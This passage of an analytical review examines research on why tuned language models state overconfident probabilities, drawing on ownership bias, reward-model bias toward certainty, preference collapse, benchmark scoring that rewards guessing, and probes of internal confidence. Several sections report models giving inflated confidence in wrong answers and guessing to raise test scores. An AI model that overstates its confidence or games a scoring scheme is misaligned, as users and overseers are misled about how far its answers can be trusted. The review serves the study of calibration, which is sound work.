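The third column of figures is the closest to ordinary use, and its values are higher than the base model's in every row. For Gemma 3 (27B), the ECE rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the root of the problem whatever the format. That holds on average, since tuning added 15.6 points and the chat format added 5.9, but not for every model. The chat format added more than tuning did for Gemma 3 (27B), by 13.1 points to 2.5, and for Llama 3.1 (70B), by 20.0 to 4.0. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the chat format reduced the error.

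Tuning made stated confidence worse, but it can't take all the blame, because the base models' stated percentages were already poor even though their token probabilities were good. Someone who answered "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the six base models had a worse Brier score than that, and so did all six tuned models in the chat format. A base model has had no particular training in answering questions about its own confidence, so its percentages may never have reflected what its token probabilities contained.

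These errors also look worse than the ones Tian and colleagues found because this test is harsher. They asked only about the answer a model preferred. Here the models had to assess three wrong answers for every right one, and most of the error comes from assigning probabilities of around 70% to plainly wrong answers.

### The same answer, shown as the model's own

The last two columns of that table come from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test of "ownership bias". They showed the model the same question and proposed answer in two versions. In one, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it, and in the other it appeared in the user's turn. Then they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

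Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Across the six models, the average difference was 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points when the model had to choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". It was 15.8 points when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and measured the token probability of "true". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35.4 points for Qwen3 (30B) and only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 (70B).

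The extra confidence was largely unrelated to whether the answer was right. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The totals were lower, from 135% to 243%, when the options appeared as the user's answers.

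The effect also appeared on questions without multiple-choice options, where stated percentages were higher for the model's own answers by 10.1 points in grade-school mathematics, 8.0 on TruthfulQA and 16.5 on an open-ended version of MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the effect too, at 11.2 points for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

Tuned models are known for agreeing with their users, which would have pushed the result in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. In most of these trials, however, the model had not given the answer itself, because the researchers wrote all four options into its turn, including the wrong ones. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may explain part of the difference.

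Ownership can't explain all of the damage from tuning. When the answer appears as the user's, the tuned models' average ECE is 42.9, only 3.6 points above the base models'. But the tuned models averaged 54.9 on plain text, where no turn marks the answer as the model's. The test also can't show that tuning created the ownership effect, because the researchers did not run base models in the chat format.

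### What "tuned" includes

All of these comparisons treat tuning as a single step, so the overconfidence could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models tuned from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, a form of preference training. They measured confidence over meanings instead of exact wordings. By this measure, even small base models were very well calibrated. In the Mistral lineage, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training than any comparison of only a base model and a tuned one, but it covers only one lineage and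 one training recipe.

There is a simple reason to expect it. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's objective, under which matching the frequencies in the data scores best. A reward works differently. Suppose that among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A with probability q and earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

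0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest when q is 100%. A model that matched the true frequencies would earn 0.58 points per question, and one that always said A would earn 0.70. The reward is linear in q, like the absolute-error score that leads forecasters to publish only 0% or 100%.

That calculation doesn't involve an audience, so a program that marks answers right or wrong would have the same effect on token probabilities as people who prefer right answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a similar argument and tested it at Amazon on Qwen3 (4B), which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further on seven tasks with known answers. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 16.3 points to 3.4, while DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. The researchers scored the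 model on the same seven tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on others.

Xie and colleagues measured token probabilities, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. The calculation explains why a rewarded model's token probabilities become extreme, but not why the model would also write "95%" when someone asks how sure it is. Neither result separates the effect of rewarding what people like from the effect of rewarding other things.

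### Leading models in 2026

Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the best-known commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions. Developers could publish the comparison themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. In a separate position paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

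Independent tests can still measure how well the finished models are calibrated. The results depend heavily on how difficult the questions are, and some models are underconfident.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, is one of the few prominent tests with a calibration score. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, ranks models on it by accuracy but also calculates a calibration error from the confidence they state. This root-mean-square error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does, because it squares the gaps before averaging them. In the exam's original results, most models had errors above 70%. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

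Calibration error on this exam can fall because models answer more questions correctly, even if their stated confidence stays the same. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 5% of the time has an error of 85 points. If its accuracy rises to 55.5% and its stated confidence stays at 90%, the error drops to 34.5 points. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, listed 55.5% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August 2026.

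Most tests award zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, citing work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to penalize confident errors. It tests 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions require spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

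Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, and was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, with average confidence below its accuracy on all four kinds of question. The researchers call it the best-calibrated model, but, as with the aircraft-icing forecasts, a good Brier score can accompany a consistent bias.

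Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, also found underconfidence in newer models. One test in this audit was a deliberately easy quiz in which models read values off images of charts and tables. The quiz had 34 questions, each in three variants.

| Model (developer) | Answers right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% |
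| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Sánchez also tested the models on 41 harder questions that required combining facts from several financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence again averaged about 98%, but its accuracy fell by about 15 points, to a little over 80%. Its good result on the charts may therefore owe more to the easy questions than to its confidence being lower when it was likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents when the evidence was easy to find. Sánchez warns that several of the audit's conclusions depend on how strictly the grader marks the answers.

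Grading errors can make a model look more overconfident than it is, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as an overconfident error if the grader marks it wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) hand-checked every TriviaQA answer from two models that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Several were correct, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell", and in one case the key was mistaken. After corrections, and with one disputed question removed, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%.

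On the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 2.9 points, and Claude Sonnet 5's had an ECE of 4.8. These are good results, though each model made fewer than ten errors, and GPT-4 had already reached 2.4 points on TriviaQA in 2023. DeepSeek Flash was nearly calibrated here but clearly underconfident when the researchers asked about its answers in a second request, where its average confidence was 77.6%, well below its accuracy.

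The most extreme overconfidence appeared in a test that was more like weather forecasting than any quiz, because the model gave its probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability, then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or they were stated incorrectly.

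| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 9 |

The forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implied that the model would solve about 54 of the open research problems. It solved nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

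Asking for 100 problems that the model rated at 50% or more may have pushed its forecasts up, because there may not have been that many within its reach. In that case, a calibrated forecaster would have returned a shorter list, but a model trained to do as its users ask might have filled the quota anyway. The model made no forecasts below 50%, so its calibration in that range is unknown.

The forecasts were still informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it solved, so a mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with those.

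## Does human preference cause the overconfidence?

If people's preference for confident answers makes models overconfident, each stage of preference training should show an effect. Raters, the people who compare answers, would choose confident answers more often than the quality of those answers justifies. Reward models trained on their choices would score such answers higher. The assistant would then become more confident than it was after supervised fine-tuning, without a matching increase in accuracy. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, though mostly in different models and datasets, and the evidence is strongest for the reward models.

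### What raters chose

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines four datasets used to train a public reward model. Each dataset contains pairs of texts and records which text in each pair the rater chose. The paper counts the texts with expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
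|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Expressions of certainty and expressions of doubt were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than statements with added certainty. They chose statements that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with added certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of added certainty.

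The raters favoured plain statements over openly certain or uncertain ones, the equivalent of preferring "rain today" to "definitely rain today" or "perhaps rain today". This preference can still reward confidence, because in a separate experiment by the same researchers, people relied on plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" about as readily as on openly certain ones.

But the differences are small. If the datasets hold equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose about 47% of the texts that expressed doubt and 48% of those that expressed certainty. Raters may also have been reacting to accuracy rather than to the doubt itself. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. If the texts in the datasets followed a similar pattern, a rater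 who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected doubtful texts more often. Price and Stone avoided this problem by giving their two financial advisers the same number of correct calls, but the preference datasets have no such control. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of its recorded choices may not be human.

### How reward models score doubt

Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model itself, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it 183 questions about capital cities, each followed by a phrase that might open an answer. Plain phrases averaged a score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82, and phrases of doubt −1.86.

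Under the usual formula for reward models, a lead of 5.89 points predicts that people would choose the plain phrase over the doubtful one 99.7% of the time. The raters' preference was much weaker than that, so the reward model may have greatly overestimated it. The comparison is rough because the raters judged whole texts, while the reward model scored fragments such as "I think it's".

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones that were at or near the top of a leading benchmark. It used complete answers to questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

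A reward model that can do the task should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at scoring correct answers above wrong ones also fell, by an average of 22.6%. This is much better evidence of a bias than the rater data, because the researchers changed only the wording and knew which answers were right.

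### A random number at the end of the answer

Reward models also respond to stated confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer, choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Before each question, they included an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10.

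The table shows results for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant trained with DPO. Tulu 2 DPO can serve as a reward model because DPO training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to the starting model.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer: high confidence v. low | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Worse answer: high confidence v. low | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
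| Worse answer with high confidence v. better answer with low | 1,754 to 1,198 | 1,063 to 1,922 |
| Worse answer v. better answer, no scores | 231 to 2,737 | 745 to 2,240 |

The first row is reasonable in itself, since good answers deserve high confidence. The second row is more worrying, because ArmoRM favoured high confidence on the worse answers too. In the third row, adding the random numbers raised the share of pairs in which ArmoRM favoured the worse answer from 8% to 59%. Tulu 2 DPO showed a much weaker effect. It favoured high confidence only about 60% of the time, and it still usually scored the better answer higher when the worse answer had the higher confidence number.

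The "worse" answers in this benchmark are not always wrong. One rejected answer gives sensible instructions for detailing a car, so a score of 9 might suit it better than a 2.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a confidence score, all 15 models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high numbers, and ten usually chose a worse answer with high confidence over a better one with low confidence. Without that prompt, none of the 15 usually chose the worse answer. ArmoRM's mistakes fell from 1,754 to 322, and one model, StableLM 2, favoured low numbers. Most of the others still favoured high numbers when the answers were identical, but the bias was usually smaller.

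Raters probably did not teach the models this preference directly, because the datasets used to train reward models rarely include stated confidence scores. The models may have generalised from penalising doubtful words to penalising low numbers. They may also have scored "10" highly because it is a good mark in a review. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models give higher scores to particular numbers on a rating scale, and used "low", "medium" and "high" instead. Even then, the confidence label that a reward model scored highest correlated only weakly (0.00 to 0.35) with whether the model could identify the correct answer.

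### Before and after preference training

A biased reward model may not produce an overconfident assistant. Training may stop before the bias has much effect, or the training conversations may contain few chances to express confidence. Fein and colleagues did not test whether the biases they found carry over to trained assistants.

Leng and colleagues first compared two publicly available assistants with the fine-tuned models they came from. One assistant had been trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, and the other with DPO. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The fine-tuned models used a wider range of scores, while both preference-trained models gave mostly high ones. A preference for confidence would produce this change, but a shift towards high scores worsens calibration only if accuracy does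 not rise by as much.

The researchers then ran PPO themselves on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B). They tested the resulting models on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 tests per model. The table shows averages over those tests.

| Training | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: ECE | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
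| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 38.7 | 58.5% | 36.9 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 35.5 | 59.5% | 36.9 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 58.8% | 40.3 | 59.6% | 37.3 |
| PPO with confidence requests and a corrected reward model | 60.2% | 31.5 | 59.6% | 29.9 |

Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they say it made calibration worse. The ECE fell in nine of the 12 tests for Llama 3 and in four of the 12 for Mistral. On average, it fell by about three points for Llama 3, whose accuracy rose by about four, and did not change for Mistral. Similarly, their DPO models had a lower ECE than the fine-tuned models in 16 of 24 tests.

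Most of the overconfidence existed before preference training. When the fine-tuned Llama 3 answered grade-school mathematics questions without writing out its reasoning, it was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 86 points. Those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98%, so preference training could raise it very little.

Ordinary PPO may have done so little because its training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model rarely had a stated number to reward. In the third version, shown in the third row of results, the researchers added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama 3's average ECE rose to 40.3 points, higher than before preference training. On the mathematics questions it was now right 10.5% of the time with an ECE of 89.5 points, so it must have claimed full confidence in practically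 every answer. Mistral's average barely changed.

So a reward model's bias can raise an assistant's stated confidence when the training conversations include such statements, though it clearly did so in only one of these two models. Ordinary conversations seldom include percentages but often include phrases such as "I think", so ordinary preference training might affect an assistant's use of these phrases more than the percentages it gives.

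Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in the words models use to express confidence. They compared a base model, a supervised fine-tuned model and an RLHF model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way. This fits the theory well, but the researchers did not train these models, so the versions may have differed in other ways.

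### Correcting the reward model

PPO-M, a method from Leng and colleagues shown in the last row of the table, comes closest to intervening on the suspected cause. They made a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both the better and the worse answer in each pair, then trained the reward model further to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On the worse answers, the original Llama 3 reward model had favoured high confidence by 2,785 to 177, while the corrected one favoured low confidence by 1,855 to 1,127.

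The models in the third and fourth rows of the table were trained with the same prompts and method, and differed only in the reward model. The corrected reward model produced a lower ECE in all 24 tests, by an average of 8.8 points for Llama 3 and 7.3 for Mistral. Accuracy was about the same for Mistral and slightly higher for Llama 3. This is strong evidence that how the reward model scores confidence affects the confidence the assistant states.

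The PPO-M result is weaker evidence that the reward model's original bias caused the overconfidence. PPO-M replaces the reward for high confidence with a reward for fitting confidence to the answer, rather than simply removing it, so it can reduce overconfidence that has other causes. The resulting models were better calibrated than before preference training, so the method must also have corrected overconfidence that the reward model had not caused.

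A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. The training program removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score what is left, and then adjusts that reward:

adjusted reward = r + w(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

In this formula, r is the reward for the answer alone, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w sets how strong the adjustment is. Leng and colleagues set w to 2. If r̄ is 1, an answer with a reward of 3 and a stated confidence of 90% has 1.6 added to its reward. An answer with a reward of −1 and the same confidence has 1.6 subtracted. This method also gave a lower ECE than PPO with the original reward model and confidence requests in all 24 tests. Its ECE averaged 27.1 points for Llama 3 and 32.4 for Mistral.

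However, PPO-C is not a proper scoring rule, because its adjustment is linear in s, like the absolute-error score for forecasts. A model would do best to state 100% if it expected an above-average reward and 0% if it expected a below-average one. The method improved calibration in these experiments, but longer training could push the stated confidence to those extremes.

A similar correction for DPO adds the four-version comparisons to its objective. Leng and colleagues compared the corrected method with ordinary DPO on the same additional pairs of answers, and the correction lowered the ECE in 22 of 24 tests.

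### Causes that need no taste for confidence

Preference training could make a model overconfident even if raters didn't care about confidence. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, perhaps because it is friendlier. A model that reflected their views would split its probability 70 to 30 between the two answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) explains that preference-trained models typically give A more than its 70% share, a problem known as preference collapse. DPO, for example, rewards the model for widening the gap between the chosen answer and the rejected one. If the data contain only one person's choice for each pair, nothing in them stops the model at 70%.

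Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. Three of the four models they tested were trained with DPO, and those three had ECEs of 15.6 to 20.1 points. They chose the models partly for their poor calibration, so we cannot use those figures to estimate how common or severe the problem is. Preference collapse also explains only the token probabilities, not the percentages that models write in their answers.

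If preference collapse is responsible, training on people's choices causes the overconfidence, but even raters who disliked confident answers could produce the same extreme token probabilities. The comparison with weather services that feared their viewers' complaints would then be misleading, because the raters would not have wanted the overconfidence.

Training on checkable answers involves no audience, and the reward calculation in the previous section predicts extreme token probabilities there too. Xie and colleagues' results support this less clearly than their summary suggests. In a model already trained with reinforcement learning, further reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 16.3 points to 13.5, and DPO lowered it to 11.7. The researchers attribute both improvements to higher accuracy. The model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones after the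 further reinforcement learning, and slightly worse after DPO. Neither method therefore repaired the existing overconfidence, but the experiment does not show that these methods created it. The model's developer may have done so earlier, with the same kind of training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) treats the loss of calibration in this kind of training as a problem in its own right and proposes a way to restore calibration.

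Another possible cause is the way developers test their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that developers reward such guesses by aiming for high scores on tests that count "I don't know" as a failure.

On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit.

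This is the scoring problem that worried Murphy and Epstein in 1967. It also involves an audience indirectly, because developers want high scores partly to impress people who read leaderboards. But the pressure comes from the marking scheme, not from anyone's liking for confident language. The marking scheme also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A grader that looks only at the date would give the same mark to "It's 7 March" and "It's 7 March, but I'm only 10% sure".

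Models may also learn confidence by imitation. People who don't know the answer to a question are less likely to write one, so written answers tend to sound confident. Zhou and colleagues' results count against this explanation for base models, which expressed doubt more often than certainty. Imitation is more plausible during supervised fine-tuning, when a model trains on example answers that may be full of facts it hasn't learned. It might then copy the confident tone without learning the facts.

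Fine-tuning can also pass on human preferences indirectly, because developers often train a new model on example answers written by an existing assistant. If preference training gave that assistant a confident style, the new model could learn it before raters had seen any of the new model's answers. Comparing the new model before and after its own preference training would then miss part of the effect of human preferences.

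Besides the ownership effect, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which could make a model adjust its confidence to match what the user believes. Raters who like agreement could encourage sycophancy even if they don't prefer confident answers in general.

### Following models through their training

Most of the damage to calibration should appear after supervised fine-tuning if imitation is responsible, but after preference training if raters' taste or preference collapse is responsible. Studies that separate the two stages have produced conflicting results.

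| Study | What it measured | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) | ECE | Much worse than the base model | Little further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Confidence over meanings | Better calibrated than the DPO model | Significantly miscalibrated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Words of certainty and doubt | More doubt than certainty | More certainty than doubt |
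| Leng and colleagues | Scores from 0 to 10 | Already very overconfident | Mixed |

The 2023 study is the most direct challenge to the idea that human preference is the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning significantly damaged calibration, and poorly distributed synthetic examples damaged it more. To the researchers' surprise, RLHF then made little difference, even when it ran longer.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies measured. A model could learn to avoid the word "perhaps" while its token probabilities stay the same, or those probabilities could become extreme with no change in wording. The training recipes also differed. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024), Oh and Hwang compared several models, tasks, calibration measures and ways of extracting confidence. They first found that tuning did not always worsen calibration, but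 under stricter analysis conditions it consistently did. Researchers' choices can therefore affect the result, and a study of one model with one measure cannot settle the question.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The first step would be to test the raters. Researchers could take answers whose accuracy they know and write three versions of each: plain, certain and doubtful. They would show each rater one version at random, next to the same rival answer. Any difference in how often raters chose the three versions would come from the wording alone. Researchers could also let half of the raters check the facts. If audiences reward confidence mainly when they can't see outcomes, as the experiments with human advisers suggest, the raters who can check should penalize doubt less when the answer is right, and certainty more when it is wrong, than the raters who can't.

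The second step would be to train several copies of the same fine-tuned model in different ways.

| Further training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| More supervised fine-tuning | The effect of additional training by itself |
| Preference training on ordinary answers | All the effects of human preference together |
| Preference training on pairs edited to sound equally sure, with new choices from raters | Preference training without a taste for confidence |
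| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A reward without an audience |

If raters' taste is the cause, the second copy should become more overconfident than the third. If preference collapse is the cause, the second and third copies should have similarly extreme token probabilities, more extreme than the first copy's. If any strong reward has this effect, the fourth copy should look like the second and third. If imitation is the main cause, the model should already be badly overconfident before the experiment, and none of the four kinds of training should add much.

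Researchers would need to measure token probabilities, stated percentages and wording on the same questions, first in the base model and then after each training stage. They would also have to report average confidence and accuracy separately, because higher accuracy alone can lower the ECE. The fine-tuning examples should come from people rather than another assistant, whose outputs could carry over preferences from its own training. Researchers would also need to test several model families, because Llama 3 and Mistral responded differently to the same change in training.

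This work doesn't require a leading laboratory. Leng and colleagues ran all of their training on four A100s, data-centre chips that first went on sale in 2020. Their PPO-C method also allows a quicker test. With w set to zero, the reward would not depend on stated confidence, so it would favour neither high numbers nor accurate ones. Comparing that run with PPO using the original reward model and the same prompts would isolate the harm done by the reward model's bias. They reported runs with w at 0.5, 1 and 2, but none at zero.

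## How closely does the model's skew resemble the weather services'?

Even if preference training makes models overconfident, they may differ from weather services in other ways. The Weather Channel started from computer-generated probabilities, and it intended at least one of its distortions, the avoidance of 50%. A language model could be just as badly calibrated without starting from a better estimate and without anyone intending the result.

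### Is there a better estimate inside the model?

A language model has no draft forecast, but each layer of its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers as the model computes the next word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to estimate whether the model's answer is right, without changing the model.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on two general-purpose GLM models and on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast real events from news articles. Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. It was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

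The "ranking" columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right forecast has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 9.3 | 4.4 | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.7 | 5.4 | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25.5 | 10.2 | 69.1% | 78.3% |

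The first row is weak evidence of a better hidden estimate. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, and only its scale was more accurate. It learned that scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Similarly, a reader could learn from rainfall records that the Weather Channel's "20%" means 5.5% without finding the company's private estimate.

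The GLM results are stronger because the probes also ranked forecasts better, which a reader could not achieve by consistently relabelling the stated numbers. Some of this advantage might have come from cases where the model had already written its answer or a probability in its reasoning. When the researchers excluded those cases, the probe's lead in ranking was 11.0 points for GLM-4.5-Air and 5.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the smaller lead could be chance.

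Other work also found useful information missing from stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe only on TriviaQA, and on other sets of factual questions the probe was better calibrated and better at ranking than stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that scored 60% to 80% at ranking on questions where the models' stated confidence did little better than chance.

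None of this shows that an audience caused the gap. Eternis-Forecaster's final training used rewards based on checkable outcomes, not on people's preferences, and its stated confidence was still too high.

### The circuit that raises confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They used small tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about three billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

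The researchers replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones. They measured how strongly the network favoured high confidence numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) before and after the swap. Where that preference fell sharply, they traced which components were responsible.

The same small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, appeared across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. In a gentler test, the researchers shifted the output of the top ten components away from high confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this lowered the ECE from 49.2 points to 11.1 for Qwen and from 57.0 to 2.0 for Llama.

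A control experiment counts against the idea that the circuit had been masking a better estimate. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with several other kinds of text. The correct answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 units, a plausible but wrong answer by 7.7, and an irrelevant phrase of similar length (such as "board game" for a question about a man's occupation) by 8.7.

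The circuit therefore responded to whether the model had given the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer was true. This adds to the ownership effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because confidence was higher for the model's own answer even though every answer appeared in the assistant's turn. However, Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which replacing the answer lowered confidence. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence through a different set of components.

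Better calibration after such a change doesn't prove there was a hidden estimate either. An ordinary statistical correction of Llama's stated confidence, fitted to half the data, reduced the ECE to 0.8 points without changing the network. Replacing the components' output with a fixed average reduced Llama's ECE to 1.8 points but gave a Brier score of 0.161. A milder change gave a better Brier score, 0.146, even though its ECE was 6.3 points. The stronger change had probably made confidence more uniform, and so less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

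Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may have strengthened the circuit. They didn't examine the base models, so their results can't show whether it did.

### Teaching a model to report what it already computes

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for an existing signal. They trained a model to state a confidence p after its answer, with a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. This reward is the negative of the Brier score, plus one point for a right answer, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right.

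Training reduced the ECE from 38.3 points to 4.9 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 35.8% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model's score was 28% lower, so training did more than make it sound less sure about everything.

Guo and colleagues compared the network before and after training. Nearly all the changes in the model's word choices were at the digits of the confidence number, but the overall pattern of its internal numbers at that point was nearly the same as before. They conclude that training sharpened an existing confidence signal and mainly changed how the model put it into words. That is reasonable, although a measure of overall similarity can miss a small change that matters.

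### Why "belief" may be the wrong word

If a model had one belief about whether its answer was right, different ways of measuring that belief should roughly agree. It should also mean the same thing on different subjects, follow the evidence for the answer, and affect what the model does next. The evidence that models meet any of these conditions is mixed at best.

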